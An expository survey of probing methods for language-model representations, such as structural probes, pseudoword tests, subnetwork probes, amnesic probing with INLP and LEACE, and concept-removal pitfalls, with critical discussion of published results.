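They compared the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages, with at most 12,000 sentences per language. The parser got more links right in seven of the nine, leading by 11.1 points in English. But the structural probe scored higher on distance correlation in every language.

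The two models' different objectives explain the reversal. The structural probe must put all the distances in a sentence in the right order, while the parser only has to make linked words closer than unlinked ones. The parser could place "chef" near "was" and every other noun equally far away, recover the whole tree, and still get a lower correlation because it didn't distinguish a distance of two from a distance of four. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore converted both models' predictions into trees and measured distances along those trees. The average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

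"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" tentatively recommends counting correct links, a measure that parsing researchers already understand, and says that anyone who proposes a new metric should show why it matters. Hewitt and Manning had argued for distances on the grounds that they explain why a verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns intervene, since the subject is closer to the verb in the tree. But this explanation only requires the subject to be near and the other nouns to be far, which the parser's cruder encoding also provides, so it does not show why the full range of distances should matter.

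A reviewer objected that the parser's training requires its output to be a tree, so its success can't show that the probe discovered trees "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. This fairly answers the charge that only the parser receives help, but the two results support different claims about BERT. A high distance correlation means that the geometry reflects tree distances throughout the sentence, while a high parser score means only that some linear map makes the right tree the shortest.

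The English result also weakens the case for the common practice of calling a probe simple because it is linear or has few weights. These two probes compute the same function of the same vectors, yet their scores differ by 11 points. That is more than the 5.5-point gap between ELMo and the best BERT layer in Hewitt and Manning's experiment, although the comparison is rough because the experiments used different treebanks.

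### Nonsense words

A linear probe may be too weak to parse a sentence by itself but still predict many of the links between words from their meanings. Someone who knows that dogs bark can guess that "dogs" is the subject of "bark" without analysing the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tried to remove such cues. They randomly replaced words in the test sentences of an English treebank with pseudowords, which look like English but have no meaning. Each pseudoword had the same part of speech and inflection as the word it replaced, and the correct tree stayed the same. They named the result after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

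They trained the structural probe and the perceptron parser on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested the probes on both kinds of sentence. They argued that if the probes extract only syntax, the probes should do equally well on both.

All the scores fell. The perceptron lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS across the three models. It still beat every baseline, and with BERT it remained 20.4 points ahead of fastText vectors joined to vectors for word position. The structural probe fared worse. Its best simple baseline ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

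Hall Maudslay and Cotterell infer that the probes rely partly on meaning, so researchers should not cite the probes' scores as evidence about syntax. They draw no conclusion about the language models, because the probes may be at fault. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but the paper's 1,361 pseudoword types were too few for that.

Some of the fall may have other causes. In "She ate the pasta with the fork", the phrase "with the fork" describes the eating, while in "She ate the pasta with the sauce", "with the sauce" describes the pasta. If pseudowords replaced the nouns, the two sentences could become identical while their correct trees still differed, so no parser or person could get both right. The models also split unfamiliar words into pieces, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the vector of the first piece. A pseudoword's ending, which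 often marks its part of speech, may therefore have reached the probe only indirectly.

The simple baselines raise a separate doubt, because they do well without using any of the words. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without labels or directions, and some are much more common than others. With directions and the treebank's 36 labels, there are over a billion. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that even near-perfect success at predicting trees without labels or directions would not demonstrate a deep grasp of syntax.

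Both probes in their experiment were linear, and both apparently used cues that they wanted to exclude. Limiting what a probe can compute doesn't limit which regularities in the data it can use, so a linear probe needs controlled test sentences as much as a perceptron does.

### Removing weights instead of adding them

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed to constrain the probe by having it remove weights from the model. A multilayer perceptron probe adds new weights on top of the model, and these may learn the task. A subnetwork probe instead searches for a part of the model that already performs the task. Each weight, or group of weights, in the encoder has a mask that either keeps it unchanged or sets it to zero. During training, the masks can take intermediate values so that gradient descent can adjust them, and a penalty encourages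 zeros. A small classification head on top of the encoder is trained together with the masks.

They compared this subnetwork probe with a one-layer perceptron on BERT and on two randomised versions of it. In one version they kept BERT's trained word vectors and reset the encoder, and in the other they reset everything. Each cell below lists the subnetwork's score first and the perceptron's second.

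| Task | Trained BERT | Encoder reset, trained word vectors | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 93.39 / 90.25 | 87.53 / 86.53 | 71.53 / 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.86 / 76.65 | 54.31 / 54.09 | 39.84 / 42.81 |
| Named entities | 87.94 / 84.80 | 68.09 / 69.35 | 30.83 / 53.25 |

The subnetwork probe scores higher than the perceptron on trained BERT in every task. Cao and colleagues also claim that it scores lower on random models, which would mean that it learns less by itself. Its score is clearly lower only for named entities on the model with everything reset. On part-of-speech tags, it scores higher than the perceptron on both random models.

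They also report that the subnetwork probe is more accurate than the perceptron probe at every level of complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to transmit the probe. With one mask per neuron, the subnetwork probe takes about 55,000 bits, whereas the full perceptron has nearly 1.2 million weights. With one mask per matrix, it takes only 72 bits and still does well on tags and parsing. But this count leaves out the classification head, which both probes train on the annotations. On tags, the 72-bit probe is little more than an ordinary linear probe on a version of BERT with some matrices switched off. A linear probe on the intact model would take no bits by this count, so it is the natural comparison for the simplest subnetwork probes.

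A more basic difficulty is that a mask changes the network, so the vectors that reach the head are no longer the ones BERT computes. Cao and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which researchers taught trained networks new tasks by masking weights alone. A successful subnetwork therefore shows that masking BERT's weights can produce a tagger, which is a weaker claim than that BERT's representations encode the tags.

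The positions of the surviving weights are more informative. In trained BERT, they lay in the lowest layers for part-of-speech tags, higher up for dependencies and higher still for named entities. Tenney and colleagues had found the same order with separate classifiers. In the version with a reset encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers. The method is still used, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

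### Working without a trained classifier

Others tried to avoid choosing a probe. In *DirectProbe*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) wanted to describe the set of all classifiers that fit a labelled dataset, called the version space. They argue that different representations may need different classifiers, and that training adds noise. On one task, classifying the meanings of prepositions, repeated runs of the same classifier differed in accuracy by as much as 8%.

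Nobody can list all those classifiers, so DirectProbe studies the gaps between labels that any classifier's decision boundary would have to pass through. It starts with every labelled vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster (the smallest convex region that contains its points) would overlap a cluster with another label. If the process ends with one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate the labels.

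For a part-of-speech task with 17 tags, the clustering method ended with 17 clusters for ELMo, both sizes of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa, but 1,487 for RoBERTa-large. A linear classifier confirmed the difference by fitting the training labels perfectly for the first four models but not for RoBERTa-large, where it still fitted 99.97% of them. The cluster count is evidently so sensitive that a few points that are hard to separate can make an almost linear encoding look very non-linear. Conversely, Cover's count implies that points in a space with enough dimensions can be separable whatever their labels. Finding 17 clusters would therefore be stronger evidence that the vectors encode part of speech if random labels on the same vectors gave many more.

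DirectProbe also measures the smallest gap between clusters with different labels. Fine-tuning BERT on the part-of-speech task widened the gap from 0.30 to 0.77 and raised the best classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 95.9%. The gap would also widen if fine-tuning only made the vectors longer. Zhou and Srikumar report that classifiers confuse labels whose clusters are close together. In tagging, 99% of errors involved label pairs in the closest of three groups, but that group contained 102 of the 136 pairs. Their evidence is stronger for relations between nouns, where 20 of the 45 pairs accounted for 93% of the errors.

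The method also predicts labels by giving each test word the label of the nearest cluster, so DirectProbe is itself a classifier built from annotated examples. Its accuracy on tags and prepositions was close to that of the best trained classifier. It needs no choice of network or random seed, but it still assumes a particular geometry, because it tests for overlap by looking for a flat boundary and measures gaps with a linear classifier.

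*Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) recommends indicator tasks, which detect a property without training an auxiliary model. Most test similarity, such as whether words that share a property have more similar vectors than words that don't. The paper reports that indicator tasks detected gender bias and morphological information that a probe did not, and it recommends reporting results from both methods.

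An indicator has no trained component, so it can't learn the task from annotations. This removes the main objection to flexible probes. However, an indicator can miss even more than a linear probe when the property occupies a small part of the space. Hewitt and Manning trained the matrix $B$ because they expected distances between whole vectors to reflect many things besides syntax. Using an indicator also gives the experimenter more influence, because the experimenter has to choose it and can fit that choice to the expected result.

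### What an unrestricted map can do

Analysts could instead read the vectors with no limit on the form of the probe. Sutter and colleagues examined the consequences of this for causal abstraction, where the analyst changes hidden states and checks the network's output. Researchers had hoped that such interventions would avoid the problems of probing, because reading information off a vector isn't enough to produce the right outputs.

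In one of their tasks, the network is given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should output "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person named second is also the giver. To test it, the analyst applies a reversible map to the hidden state, replaces the part that supposedly holds the variable with the same part from another sentence, reverses the map and lets the network continue. If the replacement comes from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the output should change to "Kristi". The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

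Their theorem that an unrestricted map can always give a perfect score depends on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. In every layer, each input must have its own hidden state, and each possible output must be reachable from some hidden state. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task.

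The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own state, a sufficiently complex map can recognise the input and look up the value the algorithm's variable would have. Because each output has some state that produces it, the map can send the altered state to one that gives the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

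Their experiments show that it is often learnable. They used three kinds of map, each corresponding to a hypothesis about encoding. The first leaves the vector unchanged and tests whether individual neurons hold the variable. The second is linear and tests whether directions hold it. The third is a reversible neural network, which can find non-linear encodings. With an eight-layer reversible network, the largest language model in the study (Pythia, with 410 million parameters) matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before it began to learn the task at about step 3,000. The two smallest models matched the algorithm less well after training than before.

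A network with random weights does not solve the task, so the theorem's last assumption fails for untrained models, and the theorem does not cover the perfect matches found on them. The map must have supplied the solution. Hewitt and Liang raised the same objection against powerful probes, and intervening on the network does not remove it.

Two of the results suggest that flexible maps have limits. One test used a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and judges whether the vectors are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. Even the non-linear map scored only about 50% there for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's lack of capacity. In the language models, the map failed to generalise to test sentences with names that did not occur in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that generalisation should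 play a larger part in such analyses. An experimenter who can't justify a linear map could at least require the map to work on new names, much as Conneau and colleagues used different target verbs in their training and test sentences.

### When a linear constraint is justified

Experimenters need no special assumption to test whether a property is linearly readable with a linear probe. But they do need one to conclude from a low score that the network doesn't encode the property. They usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is the hypothesis that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their vectors. The structural probe requires a narrower version, in which the same subspace encodes the trees of all sentences through distances.

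Each part of a Transformer first applies linear maps to its input, which gives some reason to expect useful information to be encoded linearly. But the non-linear operations that follow could also decode more complicated encodings, so Sutter and colleagues see no reason in principle why a non-linear network should encode everything linearly.

The hypothesis may also hold for one property and fail for a closely related one. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week in order around a circle. A linear probe can identify each day, because a straight line can separate any single point on the circle from the rest. It can't separate the odd-numbered days from the even-numbered ones, because the two groups are interleaved around the circle, even though the day determines whether its number is odd or even. Failure on the second task would be evidence about how the information is encoded,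 not evidence that it is missing.

Evidence from language models is similarly mixed. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped with part-of-speech tags but clearly helped with dependency links. Zhou and Srikumar found that most of their representations were linearly separable for most tasks, but the best classifier on new data was not always linear. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 to 2025 as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

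It is hard to test the hypothesis with methods that assume it. One approach is to compare different kinds of maps on the same network. In the small network for equal pairs, the linear map's score fell sharply in the third layer and the non-linear map's did not, which could mean that the third layer encodes the relations non-linearly. But the most complex non-linear maps also scored over 80% on the first layer of an untrained version of that network, so their success on a trained network is weak evidence of how that network encodes information.

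In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the eight-layer map's score was high from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. They recommend using linear maps where there is reason to believe the feature is linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity, as *Pareto Probing* does.

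The Pythia result also supports a more modest argument for linear maps, which doesn't depend on the hypothesis being true in general. The eight-layer map scored nearly 100% before the model was trained, so training could hardly have raised its score. The linear map left room for improvement, and its scores did differ between the trained and untrained models. A probe's form can be judged partly by whether it can show such a difference, though a linear probe could still miss a property that the model learns to encode non-linearly.

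## Whether a property that can be decoded is one the model uses

A probe can have the right form and beat every baseline without showing that the property affects the model's output. A layer carries a property if a probe can predict the property from the layer's vectors. The model uses the property at that layer if changing only the property's value in those vectors would change its output. Carrying a property does not imply using it, because a vector that determines the whole text also carries many facts that rarely affect the next word. Whether models use the properties that probes predict well remains an open question.

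### Training data in which the property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders on data in which a property was useless for the task, then probed the encoders for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense is the same in every pair, it cannot help a model tell entailment from contradiction. They made two more of these "control datasets", one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

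For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equal number of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They then froze all the encoders and trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units on three of Conneau and colleagues' tasks. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | GloVe vectors, ordinary data | GloVe vectors, control data | Random initial vectors, ordinary data | Random initial vectors, control data |
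|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Tense can be decoded about as well from an encoder trained only on past-tense sentences (the control) as from one trained on sentences that vary in tense. The scores differed by at most 2.7 points across four encoder designs with GloVe vectors. The lack of variation did not reduce inference accuracy on past-tense pairs either, where the control encoder did slightly better (65.1% against 63.5%).

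Much of the probe's success came from the word vectors. When the inference model was trained on all of MultiNLI, starting from random word vectors instead of GloVe cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%, even though training also adjusted the vectors. A probe on an inference model that starts from GloVe therefore measures the combined result of the inference training and the earlier training that produced the word vectors.

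Ravichander and colleagues conclude that models can learn to encode properties they do not need. But they did not compare these scores with those of an untrained encoder, so their evidence does not show that the encoding was learned. Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM, which was given trained word vectors, did almost as well on tense as the trained one, so tense may have passed from the word vectors to the sentence vector without any training of the encoder. The control datasets were also imperfect, because the automatic rule for tense agreed with the original probing labels on only 89% of sentences. Some verbs in the "past-tense" data were therefore probably in another tense.

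An artificial task avoids this second problem. Ravichander and colleagues used strings of the letters a and b as premises and hypotheses, and a premise "entailed" a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, always after the first letter. An LSTM solved the task perfectly, and a probe on its vectors detected c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer.

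Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how useful c was. The probe scored 91.1% when c appeared in every string that began with a, which gave the model part of the answer, and 93.6% when c appeared only in premises that began with a, which did not help. It reached 100% only when c occurred in exactly the entailed pairs, so that the model could have solved the task by looking for c. Encoders with smaller vectors solved the task equally well but gave lower probe scores, which suggests that encoders keep irrelevant information when their vectors have room for it.

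A property can also be easy to decode while accounting for very little of a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses probing by predicting the vectors from the properties. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could decode phonetic information, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the vectors. This doesn't prove that the model doesn't use them, since later computation can amplify a small component.

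### Removing the property and watching the predictions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's representations. If BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
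2. Project the vectors so that this probe can no longer tell them apart. If the probe relies on one direction, given by a vector $\hat w$ of length one, each vector $h$ becomes $h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w$. A probe with many labels has many directions, and the projection removes them all.
3. Train a new linear probe on the projected vectors and remove its directions too. Continue until a new probe scores no more than one point above the majority class.
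4. Pass the resulting vectors to the model's word-prediction layer and compare its predictions with the original ones.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare again.

The first three steps are known as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The comparison with random directions is needed because any large deletion harms the model. If deleting random directions harms it as much as deleting the chosen ones, Elazar and colleagues find no evidence that the model uses the property.

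The table shows results for the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT got about 94% of words right before any directions were removed. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Majority class | Probe | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
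| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a layer contains but doesn't use. A probe finds them far more often than chance, but BERT predicts words slightly better when they are removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information. When they masked the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

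The result for dependency labels is much less informative. The procedure deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, which would leave BERT with almost no information whichever directions were removed. In the masked setting it deleted every dimension, and accuracy was 4.67% with both the chosen and the random directions. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction.

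"Amnesic Probing" also reports that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (a Spearman correlation of about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.871). This is weak evidence, since with six properties only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also misleading, because the 93.5% for named entities is only 7 points above the majority-class baseline. Ranking the properties by how far the probe exceeds that baseline gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction, though part of that may arise because INLP deletes more directions when a property has more labels. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, since one clear exception refutes the rule that a model uses whatever a probe can decode.

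The loss of accuracy also varied by type of word. In the masked setting, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

The layers where a probe decoded a property best sometimes differed from those on which the predictions depended most. In the masked setting, coarse parts of speech could be decoded accurately only towards BERT's last layers, but removing this information harmed predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12.

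### What else the removal destroys

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with two methods that alter the vectors less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. *LEACE* (2023) changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. The LEACE paper proves that this condition holds exactly when every label has the same average vector.

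Each cell gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after targeted removal, followed by the percentage after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's input again included the word, and its accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
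| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions reduced performance more than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so the control failed. With the other two methods, the control succeeded every time, but the effects were much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 85 points with INLP and by only 7 to 15 with the others, so most of the loss with INLP had little to do with dependency labels. The figures come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeated runs gave similar results.

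Amnesic probing includes another check on precision, in which the experimenter attaches the true labels to the damaged vectors and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can account for the loss. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose to about 97%, above the original 94.1%, so this check does more than restore what was missing. The labels also add new information about the word, and the prediction layer has had more training.

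Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on features other than the one that encodes the property, even when that one alone would be enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a network represents each person by two numbers. The sign of the first gives their profession, which is one of two, and the sign of the second gives their gender. Six people are at $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,3)$, $(-1,-3)$, $(1,-3)$ and $(-1,3)$. A probe can predict gender perfectly from the second number alone, but common training methods favor the boundary that is furthest from the nearest points. The points nearest to the boundary based on the second number alone are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, where profession and gender have the same sign. Giving both numbers equal weight therefore increases the distance between the boundary and the nearest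 points from 1 to $\sqrt2$, so the probe does that.

Removing the probe's direction now means subtracting the average of each person's two numbers from both of them:

$$(a,b) \;\mapsto\; \Big(a-\tfrac{a+b}{2},\; b-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\Big).$$

The person at $(1,3)$ moves to $(-1,1)$, and the one at $(-1,-3)$ moves to $(1,-1)$. A classifier that reads profession from the sign of the first number misclassifies both, and it cannot classify the two nearest people, who move to $(0,0)$. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 33%, even though it never used gender. For the four people it can still classify, its answer now depends only on their gender.

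Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result and found the same effect in fine-tuned RoBERTa models. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of a concept, so that it would not use that concept. One classifier detected contradictions, and its concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. Under the same condition, accuracy fell below 60% for two tweet classifiers, whose concepts were the author's gender and race. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that all three classifiers used their concepts.

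Removing random directions as a control does not guard against this error, because random directions seldom overlap with the features that the task needs, whereas a slanted probe's direction does so systematically. More precise removal does not avoid the error either. If profession and gender are correlated, the average of the profession feature differs between the genders. Complete linear removal of gender must make those averages equal, by LEACE's theorem, so it also changes the profession feature.

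Part of speech is correlated with word identity. "The" is always a determiner, and few other words are, so erasing what distinguishes determiners also erases much of what identifies "the". This may be why the losses in the BERT experiments were largest for function words. The losses show that BERT uses something in the deleted directions, but it could be the identity of the words rather than their grammatical class.

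The objection applies mainly to positive findings. It doesn't cast doubt on the finding that BERT's last layer predicts words without the linear information about phrase boundaries, because removing too much information would have made the loss larger.

### Why one direction is not enough

Many studies remove only the direction found by a single probe and measure the change in the model's accuracy. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that this result cannot show whether the model needs the property, because the layer still encodes it. Suppose a layer stores the same value $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy gives $h'=(0,y)$, and a new probe can decode $y$ from the second copy as accurately as before. The model fails if its later layers read the first copy and succeeds if they read the second, but $y$ is still present in both cases.

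Jiang tested five architectures on three tasks, with four training runs for each combination. The models had to track a changing quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd or even. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. Ravichander and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained an encoder to hide the letter c from one classifier. That classifier's accuracy fell to about chance, but a new one detected c with 95.3% accuracy.

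Removing one direction can make an essential property look unimportant. On parity and a task that combined permutations, it reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, even though the probed quantity was the answer the models had to give and Jiang mostly removed it from the last layer. Continuing with INLP for up to 100 directions reduced that accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The opposite mistake is also possible. In a task about nested brackets, removing one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still decode the nesting depth.

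The stronger test does not always meet Jiang's standard. In 12 of the 15 combinations, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions before new probes fell to chance. For the LSTM on parity, a new probe still scored 86% after the removal, but the model had lost 97% of its accuracy above chance. By Jiang's argument, a loss of accuracy while the property is still decodable does not prove that the model needs the property. In one run with Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the Transformer, the removal succeeded, and a new probe scored 51.4%, about chance. The model still solved the task perfectly well, perhaps by using a non-linear encoding that INLP cannot remove.

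Two larger pre-trained models gave similar results on parity after fine-tuning. Removing 256 directions reduced accuracy above chance by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The removal was again mostly incomplete, however. A test that replaces a value instead of deleting it would not require complete removal, but Sutter and colleagues showed that such a test can succeed even on an untrained network if the maps it uses are unrestricted.

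### What a plain probe can still establish

Whether a model uses a property matters little to someone who wants the information itself. Ravichander and colleagues point out that people often pass a model's vectors to another system, where what the vectors contain matters however it got there. Similarly, a probe that monitors a model can be useful even if the model doesn't use the property.

A probe may even give a better answer than the model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the model had chosen the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The paper presents this as support for the view that the information was "present but not used".

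Even when a probe shows that a property is present, concluding that the model does not use it requires more evidence. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. In a numerical version of it, a model always gives option A a score of 10, and gives option B a score of 8 when B is correct and 2 when it is not. The model always chooses A, and a probe on its hidden state can correct every error, but so can anyone who looks at the score for B. The information changed the scores, but not by enough to change the choice.

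*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares what models encode about cause and effect with their yes-or-no answers. It counts a hidden state as encoding the right answer only if a linear probe recovers that answer, the probe gives the opposite answer when a minimal change to the text reverses the causal direction, and two control probes stay at chance. The paper limits its claim to a gap between hidden state and output, which it reports as the probe's accuracy minus the model's.

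Ravichander and colleagues think that a probe's failure to find a property may be more informative than its success. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information that a probe cannot find, but this holds only if the probe can extract whatever the rest of the model can. A linear probe, for example, can miss a property that the next layer computes easily.

Someone who only wants to read a property out of a model can skip the interventions, but still has to deal with correlated features. The slanted gender probe above was right about all six people, but it would misclassify someone at $(2,-1)$, even though the second number alone gives the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to measure accuracy separately on examples where the usual correlation fails, and compare it with the accuracy of a probe trained on data without that correlation.
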